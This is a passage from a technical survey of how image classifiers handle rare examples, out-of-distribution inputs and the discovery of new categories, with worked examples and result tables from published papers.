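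On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had memorisation values of 0.3 or more. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 for removing the same number of random images. The difference is small, but a random sample would also contain about a third of the memorised images. The memorised images also included outliers and mislabelled images, which probably contributed little to accuracy.

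Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs in which a memorised training image raised the chance of labelling a test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 pairs on ImageNet and 1,015 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test images, and for 774 of those, only one training image had an effect this large.

Removing the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs lowered accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the 888 affected test images, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. These training images therefore mattered mainly because each helped with one or a few test images, as the theory predicts.

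Some of the benefit is an artefact of data collection. The strongest pairs, with effects above 40 points, were almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken together. But over 80% of the effects were weaker, and most of those pairs showed similar objects in unrelated photographs. The finding suggests that deleting rare examples can seriously damage a working system while barely changing its overall accuracy.

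### When suppression is the better choice

A corrupted file that shows nothing has no correct label, so a classifier can't learn anything useful from it. Wrong labels are harder to deal with. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation, repeats Feldman's point that mislabelled examples and useful rare ones can be statistically indistinguishable during training. Under Feldman's theory, a doubtful lone example is worth keeping as long as its label is more likely to be right than any other. With two classes and a 10% chance that the label is wrong, the example's expected value is 80% of what it would be if the label were certain. That falls to 20% when the chance of error is 40%, and to zero when it is 50%.

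A photograph labelled "dog" that closely resembles fifty stored cats is probably mislabelled, and Feldman notes that memorising it can do harm. But deleting every example that disagrees with its neighbours goes too far, because Wilson's editing rule did this and removed the lone member of a class. It is better to recheck the label if the neighbours are close, and to hold the example if they are far away.

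Poisoning is another reason for caution. Someone who can submit inputs may try to plant a false label, and a single planted example can look like a rare case. An attacker can also send ten similar images to imitate a new category. Counting independent sources instead of images makes poisoning harder, and so does refusing to learn from labels the sender supplied.

Privacy can also justify limiting what a model learns from one example, especially if that example is a medical record. Differentially private training limits each example's influence, but Feldman cites results in which it lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on house numbers. It also adds random noise, so failure to learn rare examples may explain only part of the drop. Feldman and Zhang warn that any technique that limits memorisation will hurt under-represented groups most.

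A category may also be real but have too few examples for a system to learn it. The system can still use those examples to recognise when to withhold a diagnosis.

### Rare skin conditions as a group of outliers

*Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) studied photographs of 14,427 dermatology cases. About 78% showed one of 26 conditions with at least 100 cases each. The others showed 199 rarer conditions, some with only one case. The paper cites earlier work in which class rebalancing and few-shot learning did little for such rare conditions.

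They therefore kept the 26 common conditions as diagnoses and wanted the network to withhold a diagnosis for any other condition. They trained on 68 of the rare conditions, used 66 others to choose settings, and tested on the remaining 65, so every rare condition in the test was new to the network.

Their method gives each of the 68 rare conditions its own class, then adds up their probabilities to get the OOD score. Suppose a photograph gets 0.30 for eczema, 0.15 for the other common conditions together, and less than 0.05 for each rare one. Eczema is the most likely single class, but the rare conditions add up to 0.55, which suggests withholding the diagnosis. The training loss has one term for naming the exact condition and another, weighted 0.1, for telling common conditions from rare ones.

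| Method | AUROC | Accuracy on common conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.681 | 69.1% |
| Softmax baseline | 0.721 | 69.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 0.729 | 68.2% |
| One class for all rare conditions | 0.756 | 72.8% |
| One class for each rare condition | 0.783 | 75.6% |
| The same, plus the common-or-rare term | 0.794 | 74.0% |

Giving rare conditions separate labels helped detection, even though many had too few cases for the system to offer them as diagnoses. A dermatologist's label on a rare case is therefore worth keeping even if the system never offers that diagnosis. Training on a wider variety of rare conditions probably helped too, since AUROC was only 0.731 with 17 of them and was still rising at 68. With three other ways of pretraining the network, however, the full method improved detection but lowered accuracy on common conditions by 2 to 5 points compared with grouping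 all rare conditions into a single class.

The best system, an ensemble of five networks, reached an AUROC of 0.830. Roy and colleagues gave it a penalty of 1 for a wrong diagnosis, including any diagnosis of a rare condition as a common one, and 0.5 for withholding a diagnosis on a common condition. If p is the probability that the condition is rare, and accuracy on common conditions is 76%, predicting has an expected penalty of p + 0.24(1 − p) and withholding has an expected penalty of 0.5(1 − p). Withholding has the lower expected penalty once p exceeds about 21%.

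The ensemble's total penalty for errors was lowest at a threshold that caught 92% of the rare cases. That threshold wouldn't suit ordinary practice, because rare conditions made up 44% of the test cases but only about 22% of the full dataset. The penalty was also the same for missing a life-threatening disease as for missing a harmless one. The ensemble detected high-risk conditions somewhat better, with an AUROC of 0.892, but the test had only 64 such cases.

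A system that holds rare cases still needs a rule for when a rare condition should become its own diagnosis. The minimum of 100 cases is a simple rule but a slow one, since a condition that accounts for one case in 1,000 would reach it only after about 100,000 cases in total. Which conditions count as rare also depends on the dataset. The test's rare conditions included rosacea and shingles, which dermatologists see often.

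### Detectors confuse rare classes with unknown ones

Many flagged inputs may be rare members of known classes rather than unknown objects or faulty files. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition*, found that detection is worse when training data are uneven. They trained six detectors on CIFAR-10 and on a long-tailed version in which the most common class has 100 times as many images as the rarest. The table shows four of them. The last three train on example outliers, and NTOM puts those outliers in a separate class.

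| Detector | AUROC, balanced | AUROC, long-tailed | Accuracy, balanced | Accuracy, long-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 0.859 | 0.723 | 93.5% | 72.3% |
| Outlier exposure | 0.967 | 0.899 | 92.8% | 73.3% |
| Energy with outliers | 0.966 | 0.893 | 93.1% | 74.7% |
| NTOM | 0.969 | 0.929 | 91.4% | 66.4% |

The long-tailed version usually has about a quarter as many images, so the smaller dataset may explain some of the decline. To look for other causes, Wang and colleagues plotted the features of a network trained with outlier exposure. Images from common classes, such as aeroplanes, lay well apart from the unknown images, but images from rare classes, such as horses and ships, overlapped heavily with them. The plot is indirect evidence because it doesn't give a false-alarm rate for each class.

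The overall false-alarm rate can be low even when the system flags many inputs from rare classes. If common classes make up 90% of familiar inputs and the system flags 3% of them, it can flag 23% of the rare ones and still have an overall false-alarm rate of 5%. A separate threshold for each class would prevent this, but each class would need enough held-out examples to set one. With conformal p-values, a 5% limit requires at least 19 examples, because with fewer the smallest possible p-value exceeds 0.05.

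Wang and colleagues combined outlier exposure with three standard remedies for uneven classes, but AUROC stayed between 0.893 and 0.896, slightly below outlier exposure alone. Their method, PASCL, pulls images of the same rare class together in feature space and pushes them away from outliers. It leaves common classes out of this step because they would dominate it. PASCL raised AUROC from 0.899 to 0.910 and accuracy from 73.3% to 77.1%. These gains recover about a sixth of the AUROC and a fifth of the accuracy that outlier exposure loses when the data is uneven rather than balanced.

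Later methods try other ways of separating rare classes from unknowns. In *EAT*, Wei, Wang and Zhang (2023) use several classes for outliers and paste objects from rare classes onto outlier images, so that the network learns the object and not its usual background. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning*, Miao, Pang and colleagues (2023) note that detectors also mistake unknown inputs for members of common classes. They train a single outlier class to be distinct from both common and rare classes. In *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2025) link similar images in a graph and use those links to refine the features.

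The same concern applies to groups of people who are rare in the training data. Roy and colleagues compared detection across skin types, and the ensemble's AUROC was between 0.829 and 0.848 for lighter and brown skin and 0.943 for the darkest. The last figure is based on only 28 common and 18 rare cases, so it could be off by about 8 points. More importantly, an AUROC calculated within each group can't show whether the system flags one group more often. If every score for dark skin shifted equally towards "unfamiliar", the AUROC for that group would stay the same, but false alarms would increase. Checking for that bias requires comparing false-alarm rates between groups at the threshold the system uses.

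### Odds against a new category

Some clustering models include an explicit rule for opening a category. The Chinese restaurant process, named after customers who each choose an occupied table or a new one, gives the probability of each category before the system looks at the input itself. If n is the number of past inputs, n_k the number in category k, and α a setting called the concentration,

P(category k) = n_k / (n + α) and P(new category) = α / (n + α).

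With 1,000 past inputs and α = 1, the next input has a prior probability of 400/1,001 of joining a category of 400 dogs and 1/1,001 of starting a new category. Its features must therefore be more than 400 times as likely under a new category as under "dog" for the new category to be more probable. Once the new category has five members, the prior odds favor "dog" by only 80 to 1. A higher concentration, α, makes new categories more likely. After 1,000 inputs, the process produces an average of 7 or 8 categories if α is 1 and about 47 if α is 10.

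Suppose one feature measures how unlike a dog an animal is, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among dogs. A new category could lie almost anywhere, so we give it a standard deviation of 10. The first fox starts a new category only if it lies more than about 4.1 standard deviations from the average dog. If five foxes have already formed a category centred at 4.5, the next fox joins it if it lies beyond about 3.2. The first example of a category therefore needs the strongest evidence, which fits a policy of holding an odd input until more like it arrive.

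### Distance thresholds and vigilance

DP-means turns these odds into a distance threshold. As *Bayesian Nonparametric Graph Clustering* (2015) explains, the method starts from a clustering model built on the same process, then lets the spread of each cluster shrink towards zero. Let d be the distance from an input to the mean of category k, σ the variance within a category and λ a chosen constant. Leaving out a factor that stops mattering as σ shrinks, the two options have weights of

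n_k × exp(−d²/2σ) for the known category and exp(−λ/2σ) for a new one.

With the 400 dogs, an input at d² = 5 and λ = 4, the odds favour "dog" by 243 to 1 when σ is 1 and by 2.7 to 1 when σ is 0.1. When σ is 0.05, they favour a new category by 55 to 1. As σ approaches 0, the size of the category stops mattering, and the rule becomes to open a new category whenever the squared distance to the nearest mean exceeds λ.

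DP-means is designed to minimise the sum of all squared distances plus λ times the number of categories. But it processes inputs one at a time, so it can miss a group. If λ is 4, ten nearly identical foxes, each at a squared distance of 3 from the dogs' mean, all fall below the threshold. Giving them their own category would reduce their contribution to the total from 30 to about 4, but no single fox is far enough from the mean to trigger this. This is one reason to group flagged inputs before deciding about any of them.

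DP-means is fast and about as accurate as the alternatives. *Revisiting k-means* (2011) compared the clusters DP-means found with the true classes on eight standard datasets. DP-means did better than k-means on five and better than a slower sampling method on four. Unlike DP-means, k-means needs to know the number of clusters in advance. DP-means also clustered 312,320 image patches in about 40 minutes.

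Adaptive resonance theory, which Gail Carpenter and Stephen Grossberg turned into a working classifier in 1987, has a similar setting called vigilance. In the simplest version, each input is a list of features that are present or absent. The system starts with the most promising category and calculates what share of the features present in the input also appear in that category's prototype. If the share is at least as high as the vigilance, the input joins the category. Otherwise the system tries the next category, and it creates a new one if none passes.

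For example, if a fox has ten features and the dog prototype has seven of them, the system classifies the fox as a dog at a vigilance of 0.6, but at 0.8 it creates a new category unless another existing one fits. Adding a member to a category also changes its prototype, which keeps only the features it shares with the new member, so one fox stored as a dog can remove features that help to tell dogs from foxes. A later version for labelled data raises the vigilance whenever a category predicts the wrong label, so the system draws finer distinctions only where it has made mistakes.

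These rules don't identify why an input looks strange. If a smudge on a lens is distinctive enough, each rule will create a category for it, so the checks on sensors and files have to come first. Someone also has to choose α, λ or the vigilance, and that choice depends on how fine the owner wants the categories to be.

### How people form new categories

Psychologists have used similar rules to model human learning. In *The Adaptive Nature of Human Categorization* (1991), John Anderson proposed that people put an object in the category that is most probable given its features and the sizes of the existing categories. His model has a coupling probability c, the chance that any two objects belong to the same category. The model gives the same odds as the Chinese restaurant process with α = (1 − c)/c, so c = 0.5 corresponds to the α = 1 used above. It treats a label as one more feature, so a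 category can form without anyone naming it.

SUSTAIN, a model that Bradley Love, Douglas Medin and Todd Gureckis published in 2004, starts with one cluster. When it learns from labels, it adds a cluster after a wrong prediction. Without labels, it adds one when no existing cluster matches the input well enough.

Love and colleagues tested SUSTAIN on an experiment that Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins reported in 1961. People learned to sort eight figures, which differed in three features such as colour, shape and size, into two groups of four. In the easiest version, one feature decided the group. A harder version depended on a combination of two features, such as black triangles and white squares against the rest. In the hardest, changing any one feature moved a figure to the other group, so people more or less had to memorise all eight. SUSTAIN typically used two clusters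 for the easiest version, four for the two-feature version and eight for the hardest, so the number of clusters rose with the difficulty people had. The researchers had fitted the model's settings to human learning data, so this match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

SUSTAIN also separates clusters from labels, which helps distinguish rare cases from new categories. When it misclassifies a hairless cat as a dog and somebody corrects it, it creates a new cluster with the existing label "cat". The rare case then has its own stored example without becoming a new category. An animal from a new category, such as a fox, would need both a new cluster and a new label.

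## Grouping flagged inputs into new categories

The stored inputs might include foxes, wolves and rabbits, along with cats and dogs that the detector flagged by mistake. Ordinary clustering could group them, but without labels it can't determine which differences between photographs matter. Category discovery learns this from the labelled cats and dogs.

### Two versions of the task

Novel category discovery assumes that every input in the pool belongs to a new class, while generalized category discovery also has to recognise inputs from known classes. Some papers call the generalized version "open-world semi-supervised learning", as He and colleagues note.

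The generalized version suits flagged inputs because detectors make many mistakes. In the earlier example with 1% OOD inputs, the better detector raised 578 alarms, of which only 83 were real. A method that assumes everything is new would have to put the other 495 inputs, all ordinary pets, into new classes. The generalized version can also run on all recent inputs, not just the flagged ones, so it may find the foxes that the detector accepted as dogs.

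### Contrastive training, then k-means

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Category Discovery*, introduced the generalized task with a method that first adjusts the features and then clusters them:

1. Start with a vision transformer pretrained by DINO, a method that needs no labels, and fine-tune its last block.
2. Make two randomly altered versions of every image, labelled or not. Train the network to give the two versions similar features, and to give different images different features.
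3. For labelled images, also train it to give images of the same class similar features.
4. Cluster all the features with k-means, keeping each labelled image in the cluster for its class.

Step 2 uses a contrastive loss. If s⁺ is the similarity between the two versions of an image, and the sum covers s⁺ and the similarities s to the other images in the batch,

loss = −log [exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ exp(s/τ)], with τ = 0.07.

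Suppose s⁺ is 0.9 and there is one other image. If its similarity is 0.6, the loss is 0.01, but at 0.85 the loss is 0.40, so training mostly pushes apart images with similar features. It does this even to images of two different foxes, because the loss treats every other image as different. Step 3 corrects this for cats and dogs but not for foxes, whose features stay together only because foxes look alike to the network.

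For example, suppose each image has a single feature. The labelled cats are at 0 and 1 and the labelled dogs at 10 and 11. The pool holds two cats at 1 and 2, a dog at 10, and foxes at 14, 15 and 18. The cat and dog clusters start at the averages of their labelled examples, 0.5 and 10.5, and a third cluster starts at 18. The fox at 14 is closer to 10.5 than to 18, so it first joins the dogs. The averages then move to 11.25 for the dogs and 16.5 for the third cluster. The fox at 14 is now closer to the third cluster, so it moves there. All three foxes are then in the same cluster, and the assignments stop changing.

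If the third cluster starts at 2 instead, it ends up with only the one cat at 2, and all three foxes are grouped with the dogs. The method then stops at this wrong answer because every image is already in its nearest cluster. Alongside their published code, Vaze and colleagues warn that the method can be sensitive to a bad start and suggest trying more starting positions.

Other clustering methods can replace k-means. *Guided Cluster Aggregation* (Otholt, 2024) builds small, pure clusters and merges them in stages, which worked better in most tests, especially when the classes were very similar.

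### Clustering accuracy

A discovered group has a number but no name, so ordinary accuracy doesn't apply to it. Researchers instead match each cluster with a different true class, in whichever way makes the most inputs correct:

clustering accuracy = (largest number of inputs correct under any one-to-one matching) / (number of inputs).

Suppose there are 50 foxes and 50 wolves.

| | Foxes | Wolves |
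|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 45 | 15 |
| Cluster 2 | 5 | 35 |

Matching cluster 1 with foxes and cluster 2 with wolves makes 45 + 35 = 80 of the 100 inputs correct. The opposite matching makes 15 + 5 = 20 correct. Clustering accuracy uses the better matching, so it is 80%. With many classes, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best matching without trying them all.

The measure uses the true labels to choose the matching, which makes poor results look slightly better than they are. With K clusters and K classes, the score can't fall below 1/K, so the worst possible score for two classes is 50%.

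### A classifier with room for new classes

*Parametric Classification for Generalized Category Discovery* (Wen, Zhao and Qi, 2022) replaces k-means with a trained classifier called SimGCD. The classifier has one prototype, a learned vector, for each known class and each expected new class. It computes the cosine similarity between an image's features and each prototype, divides the similarities by a temperature, and applies softmax to get the class probabilities.

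Labelled images train the classifier in the usual way. For each unlabelled image, the classifier's prediction for one altered version is the target for its prediction on the other. The target uses a lower temperature, which makes it more confident than the prediction. If the cosines are 0.6 for "dog" and 0.5 for the first new class, "dog" gets 73% in the prediction, at a temperature of 0.1, and 92% in the target, at 0.04.

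This procedure can reinforce mistakes. The "dog" prototype is trained on labelled examples, while the new one starts at random, so early in training many foxes match the "dog" prototype best. Their training targets are then also "dog", with higher confidence. Wen and colleagues examined two earlier methods and found that both often put new-class images into known classes and spread their predictions unevenly over the classes.

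Their remedy is to reward high entropy in the average prediction for a batch. If the classifier splits a batch evenly between cats and dogs and never uses a third prototype, the entropy is 0.69. Using all three equally raises it to 1.10, so the reward pushes some images towards the unused prototype. This favours equally common classes, which are rare in practice, but the method also helped on Herbarium 19, a plant dataset with very uneven classes. Its new-class accuracy there was 36.4%, compared with 27.0% for the k-means method.

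The bias doesn't disappear completely. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on known classes peaked early in training and then slowly fell as accuracy on new classes improved, so stopping training earlier favours the known classes.

The classifier is also much faster than the k-means method. It sorted the unlabelled images in a bird dataset in 18 seconds, while k-means took 9 minutes. On Herbarium 19, the classifier took 3.5 minutes and k-means took 2.5 hours.

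### How well the methods work

The next table comes from a comparison in *Relational Retrieval* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Each pair of figures gives clustering accuracy in percent, first for known classes and then for new ones. The bird and car datasets are fine-grained, with classes such as similar species or car models, and the other two datasets are more varied.

| Method | Birds (CUB) | Stanford Cars | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
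|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means on DINO features, no labels | 38.9 / 32.1 | 10.6 / 13.8 | 52.2 / 50.8 | 75.5 / 71.3 |
| UNO+ (earlier classifier) | 49.0 / 28.1 | 70.5 / 18.6 | 80.6 / 47.2 | 95.0 / 57.9 |
| Vaze and colleagues | 56.6 / 48.7 | 57.6 / 29.9 | 76.2 / 66.5 | 89.8 / 66.3 |
| SimGCD | 65.6 / 57.7 | 71.9 / 45.0 | 81.2 / 77.8 | 93.1 / 77.9 |
| DebGCD | 71.8 / 63.5 | 81.6 / 57.4 | 84.6 / 79.9 | 94.3 / 81.6 |
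| Xu and colleagues | 73.2 / 64.8 | 81.0 / 57.8 | 85.1 / 81.0 | 93.8 / 82.1 |

Every method that uses labels does worse on new classes than on known ones. UNO+ shows this bias most clearly, with a gap of 52 points on cars. The gap is smallest for SimGCD and its successors on CIFAR-100, at 3 to 5 points, but these methods still have a gap of more than 20 points on cars.

Labels don't always help with grouping the new classes. On ImageNet-100, plain k-means, which uses no labels, grouped them more accurately than Vaze and colleagues' method (71.3% against 66.3%). DINO's features already suited those images because it was pretrained on ImageNet. On cars, where plain k-means is nearly useless, labels more than doubled new-class accuracy.

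The last two rows are too close to rank. Published figures for a single method can differ by more than the gap between them. For new CIFAR-100 classes, Vaze and colleagues list 57.0% in their paper and 59.1% in a re-run, while the table gives 66.5%. Xu and colleagues' method also builds on both SimGCD and DebGCD, so one would expect a small gain over them.

He et al. reran many of these methods under common conditions. They conclude that the methods benefit from large pretrained networks, training on easy examples before hard ones, and extra information such as class hierarchies. The problems they list as unsolved are assigning inputs to classes, estimating the number of classes, and handling scenes with many objects.

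A real pool is also likely to be harder to group than the ones in these tests. The bird dataset has about 30 images per species, and half of its species are new. But a wildlife camera might record five foxes among hundreds of dogs.

### How many new classes are there?

The results in the table assume that the system knows the number of classes, which nobody would know for a real pool. Vaze and colleagues estimate it from the labelled data:

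1. Choose a total number of classes, K, and run k-means on all the images without using the labels.
2. Measure clustering accuracy on the labelled images only.
3. Try other values of K, using a standard search procedure called Brent's algorithm, and keep the one with the highest accuracy.
4. Subtract the number of known classes.

Choosing the wrong number of clusters, K, also lowers accuracy on the known classes. Suppose there are 100 labelled cats and 100 labelled dogs. If K is too small, k-means may merge them into one cluster, giving 50% accuracy. If K is too large, it may split each class into two equal clusters, and accuracy is again 50%. Between these extremes, each class can have its own cluster. *Generalized Category Discovery* reports a roughly bell-shaped curve of accuracy against K on every dataset tested, with its peak near the true number of classes.

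This works only if the new classes are about as finely divided as the known ones. If the known classes are "cat" and "dog", the estimate will probably include foxes as one class, even if the owner wants red foxes and Arctic foxes kept apart. Two known classes are also very little evidence to base an estimate on. Seven of the eight datasets that Wen and colleagues used have at least 50 known classes.

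Work by He and colleagues describes several ways to estimate the number of new categories. DTC, an early method for novel category discovery, treats some known classes as unlabelled "probe" classes and checks how well clustering recovers them at each candidate number of categories. GPC instead splits and merges clusters during training.

Underestimating the number of classes is usually worse than overestimating it. Suppose there are 100 known classes and 100 new ones, all the same size, but the classifier has only 150 prototypes. If each known class keeps its prototype, 50 are left for the new classes, so accuracy on the new classes can't exceed 50%. An extra prototype causes errors only on the inputs assigned to it. If 10 of 50 foxes are assigned to it, the other 40 can still count as correct, and a person who looks at both groups can merge them.

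Wen and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. Too few prototypes severely limited the discovery of new classes, while too many did less harm on datasets of varied objects and sometimes helped. A stronger entropy reward made the classifier robust to a wrong number of prototypes and left most of the surplus ones unused, which is a little surprising because the reward by itself favours using all of them. But too strong a reward could hurt accuracy on new classes when the number was right.

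### When the matching hides mistakes

Clustering accuracy treats every output as an unnamed group. That is reasonable for k-means, but a classifier such as SimGCD has outputs that already mean "cat" or "dog". Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery*, show that matching these outputs freely can hide serious errors. Their example, with dogs as the known class and foxes as the new one, looks like this:

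| | Dogs | Foxes |
|---|---|---|
| Output "dog" | 7 | 46 |
| New output | 44 | 5 |

If outputs are scored by the names the classifier learned, only 7 + 5 = 12 of the 102 images are correct, or 12%. The usual measure allows the "dog" output to be matched with foxes and the new output with dogs, which makes 90 images correct, or 88%. The classifier has separated the animals fairly well, but in use it would label nearly every fox as a dog.

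Wang and colleagues propose keeping the known outputs fixed and matching only the new ones. The usual measure overstated new-class accuracy by up to 25.63 points compared with this stricter one, with the largest gap on Herbarium 19. The difference was negligible on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100. Published results for classifiers on fine-grained data, including those for birds and cars in the table, may therefore be too high. The ImageNet-100 column is probably little affected.

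A team can still use the ordinary measure if it only wants groups for a person to inspect, but it should use the stricter one if it plans to let the classifier label new inputs directly.

### Conflicts between the two training signals

Labelled and unlabelled images can pull the network in different directions. Zheng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in Gradient Entanglement*, measured this conflict in two ways. The first compares the direction in which labelled images alone would change the network with the direction in which all images together change it:

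deviation = 1 − cosine of the angle between the two directions.

If the labelled images pull along (1,0) and the unlabelled ones along (0,1), the combined direction is (1,1). The cosine of the angle between (1,0) and (1,1) is 0.71, so the deviation is 1 − 0.71 = 0.29. In SimGCD, the deviation grew throughout training, so the unlabelled images increasingly interfered with what the network learned about known classes.

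The second measure, overlap, is the share of the new classes' squared feature length that lies in the main directions of the known classes. If the known classes vary mainly in the first direction, a fox at (3,1) has an overlap of 9/10. In SimGCD, the overlap rose sharply early in training and stayed high. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the labelled images draw new classes into the region of the known ones and make them harder to separate.

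High overlap between the main directions of two categories' features doesn't prove that a classifier can't separate them. Cats and dogs share the same main directions, and the classifier separates them well because they occupy different positions along those directions. But a cat-and-dog classifier may not separate the features of foxes from those of dogs.

Zheng and colleagues' remedy uses a reference network trained only on labelled images to keep the features of known classes from drifting. It also weakens the part of each unlabelled image's training signal that lies in the known classes' main directions, but less for images that seem to belong to a known class. They report that adding this remedy to several existing methods improved them, including some that use clustering instead of a classifier.

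### Video

Grouping actions in video adds problems. Safaei and Patel (2026) point out in *Video Generalized Category Discovery* that two videos of the same action can look very different, and that motion blur or a cluttered background can change the features from one frame to the next. Video networks also often start from smaller, more specialised training sets than image networks.

The method builds on SimGCD. It adds eight small expert modules to several layers of the network, half of them for known classes and half for new ones. One training term spreads the work among the experts. Another penalises switching experts between consecutive frames of a video. The penalty is 0.1 for a switch within the same half and 1 for a switch between halves, so training strongly discourages treating one frame as a known action and the next as a new one.

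Safaei and Patel report better results than SPTNet, a strong image method, on three sets of action videos, especially for new classes. But their method uses the network's own predictions to decide which half of the experts each unlabelled video trains, so a new action that looks like a known one can still train the wrong experts.

### What do the groups mean?

A set of photographs can usually be grouped correctly in more than one way. For example, photographs of a fox in snow, a fox in a forest, a wolf in snow and a wolf in a forest can be grouped by species or by background. They could also be grouped by pose, time of day or camera.

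Clustering groups inputs by whichever difference is largest in the features. Suppose four photographs show a fox in snow, a fox in forest, a wolf in snow and a wolf in forest. Foxes and wolves are 2 units apart on one feature, and snow and forest are 3 units apart on another. With two clusters, k-means minimises the sum of squared distances to the cluster averages. Grouping by background gives a sum of 4 and grouping by species gives 9, so k-means groups the photographs by background. If training doubles the species feature, the sums become 16 and 9, and k-means groups them by species.

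The labelled classes can change how much background affects the grouping. If the training set has cats in snow and cats in forests, all with the same label, contrastive training pulls them together and reduces the effect of background. Labels such as "snow" and "forest" would increase it. The doctoral thesis *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (Sun, 2023) illustrates how different known classes can lead to different new clusters in the same data.

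Pretraining also influences how inputs are grouped. *Sharpness-aware Dynamic Anchor Selection for Generalized Category Discovery* (2025) attributes part of SimGCD's remaining bias to the pretrained network's preference for particular visual patterns. Clevr-4, a dataset described by He and colleagues, was designed to test for such preferences using simple images that can be correctly grouped in several ways, such as by shape or colour. It revealed possible biases in DINO and another widely used pretrained network.

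Labels can also fail to settle how new inputs should be grouped. If every labelled cat was indoors and every labelled dog outdoors, the labels fit a grouping by location as well as one by species. Wen and colleagues note that labels for everyday objects may be a poor guide to discovering bird species, and that very large sets of labels contain classes that overlap or differ in how specific they are.

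A person therefore has to check what the images in each group have in common. A quick way to start is to look at a few images from the middle of each group and a few from its edge. The camera records from triage also help, since images from a single camera may share only their background. If a group is based on the wrong difference, it is better to label some examples and retrain the model than to rename the group, because the same features would produce the same mistake next time.

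### Discovering classes one input at a time

The methods described so far need the whole pool at once. Researchers have developed on-the-fly category discovery for systems that have to assign each input as it arrives. Like the distance and vigilance rules, on-the-fly methods decide from a single input whether to open a new category, but they learn their features from the labelled classes.

He and colleagues describe two methods that turn features into short binary codes. SMILE treats every distinct code as a class. If the code records only whether each feature is positive, a fox photograph with features (0.8, −0.3, 1.2, −0.1) gets the code 1010. Another photograph of the same fox might have +0.1 as its last feature, so it would get the code 1011 and be put in a second class.

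If a code has 12 bits and each bit independently matches the class's usual code 95% of the time, only 54% of the class's images will match on all 12 bits. PHE, the second method, assigns an input to an existing class if its code differs from the class's central code by at most a set number of bits, and otherwise creates a new class. Allowing one different bit would raise the share accepted to 88%. Allowing more would put more foxes in the fox class, but would also put some foxes in the dog class.

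A class opened this way is best treated as provisional. The system can sort each input immediately and also run a slower method on the whole pool every week or month, which can merge classes it had opened separately. The problem of doing this repeatedly without losing the old classes is called continual category discovery.

### Giving the groups names

Category discovery produces groups without names, such as "group 37", so someone still has to decide what each group represents. Vision-language models can suggest a name by comparing the group's images with a large vocabulary. If 60 of 100 images match "fox" best, 25 match "coyote" and 15 match "dog", then "fox" is the obvious suggestion, and the other 40 images are worth checking.

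Text can also help to form the groups, because two animals that look alike in a photograph may have different descriptions. According to He and colleagues, CLIP-GCD combines each image's features with matching descriptions from a large collection of text, and TextGCD uses text from language models such as GPT-3. Wen and colleagues suggested predicting the names of new classes directly, which would avoid the need to match groups with names afterwards.

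Wang and colleagues' SECOS uses category names to classify images, so measuring its accuracy doesn't require matching. But it receives the names of the new classes in advance, which makes its task easier than ordinary discovery, so its results aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

A vision-language model will find a best match for any set of images, so a suggested name doesn't show that the group is a real category. For example, the model might label photographs from a smudged lens "fog". It can also give an unusual category the name of a more common relative, such as "weasel" for a group of tayras.

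Names are most useful for finding mistakes in the grouping. If the best name for a new group is "dog", which is already a class, the classifier may have split off a breed that belongs in that class. If two groups get the name "fox", they may differ only in background. An expert can check these cases first, then confirm the remaining names before the classifier starts using them.

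## Adding a new category to a working classifier

Once people confirm that a group of flagged photographs shows foxes, the classifier has to start using the label "fox" without getting worse at cats and dogs. The method that takes the least work leaves the network unchanged and adds one average to a list.

### One new average

A nearest-class-mean classifier stores the average feature vector of each class and gives an input the label of the nearest average. To add an example x to a class that already has n examples, the system needs only the old mean μ and the count:

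new mean = μ + (x − μ)/(n + 1).

Suppose 20 dogs have a mean of (4,2) and a 21st dog arrives at (8.2,2). The first coordinate of the mean moves by 4.2/21 = 0.2, to give (4.2,2). Adding a new class for foxes is just as easy. The system averages the features of the labelled foxes and adds the result to its list of means, and the means for cats and dogs don't change.

Adding a class can lower accuracy on the old classes even if the classifier forgets nothing about them. For example, suppose a classifier uses a single feature with means of 0 for cats, 4 for dogs and 7 for foxes, and a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Before foxes are added, it mistakes dogs below 2 for cats, which is 2.3% of dogs. Afterwards it also mistakes dogs above 5.5 for foxes, which is another 6.7%. Dogs and foxes overlap on this feature, so any boundary between them will put some animals on the wrong side.

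### Open world recognition

*Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) builds a complete method on this kind of update. It defines open world recognition as a cycle in which a classifier labels known inputs and rejects unknown ones, people or software label the rejected inputs, and a learning step adds the new classes. The classifier has to limit its open space risk throughout, including after each addition.

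An ordinary nearest-class-mean classifier doesn't flag unfamiliar inputs, because it assigns every input to a known class. Turning the distances into softmax probabilities doesn't help. If each logit is minus half the squared distance to the class mean, an input at 40 gets a probability of practically 1 for "fox", although it is 33 units from the average fox.

Their Nearest Non-Outlier algorithm (NNO) instead gives each class a score proportional to

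1 − d/τ,

where d is the distance to the class mean, after a learned linear transformation of the features, and τ is a fixed radius. The system picks the class with the highest score, or answers "unknown" if no score is above zero. With τ = 3 and only cats and dogs known, it rejects a fox at 7.5 but labels a fox at 6.5 as a dog. People then label the rejected inputs, and the system adds a mean for each new class.

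Bendale and Boult proved that a threshold on scores of this kind can reduce open space risk to any chosen level. They also warn that a threshold strict enough to eliminate the risk may produce a classifier that barely generalises.

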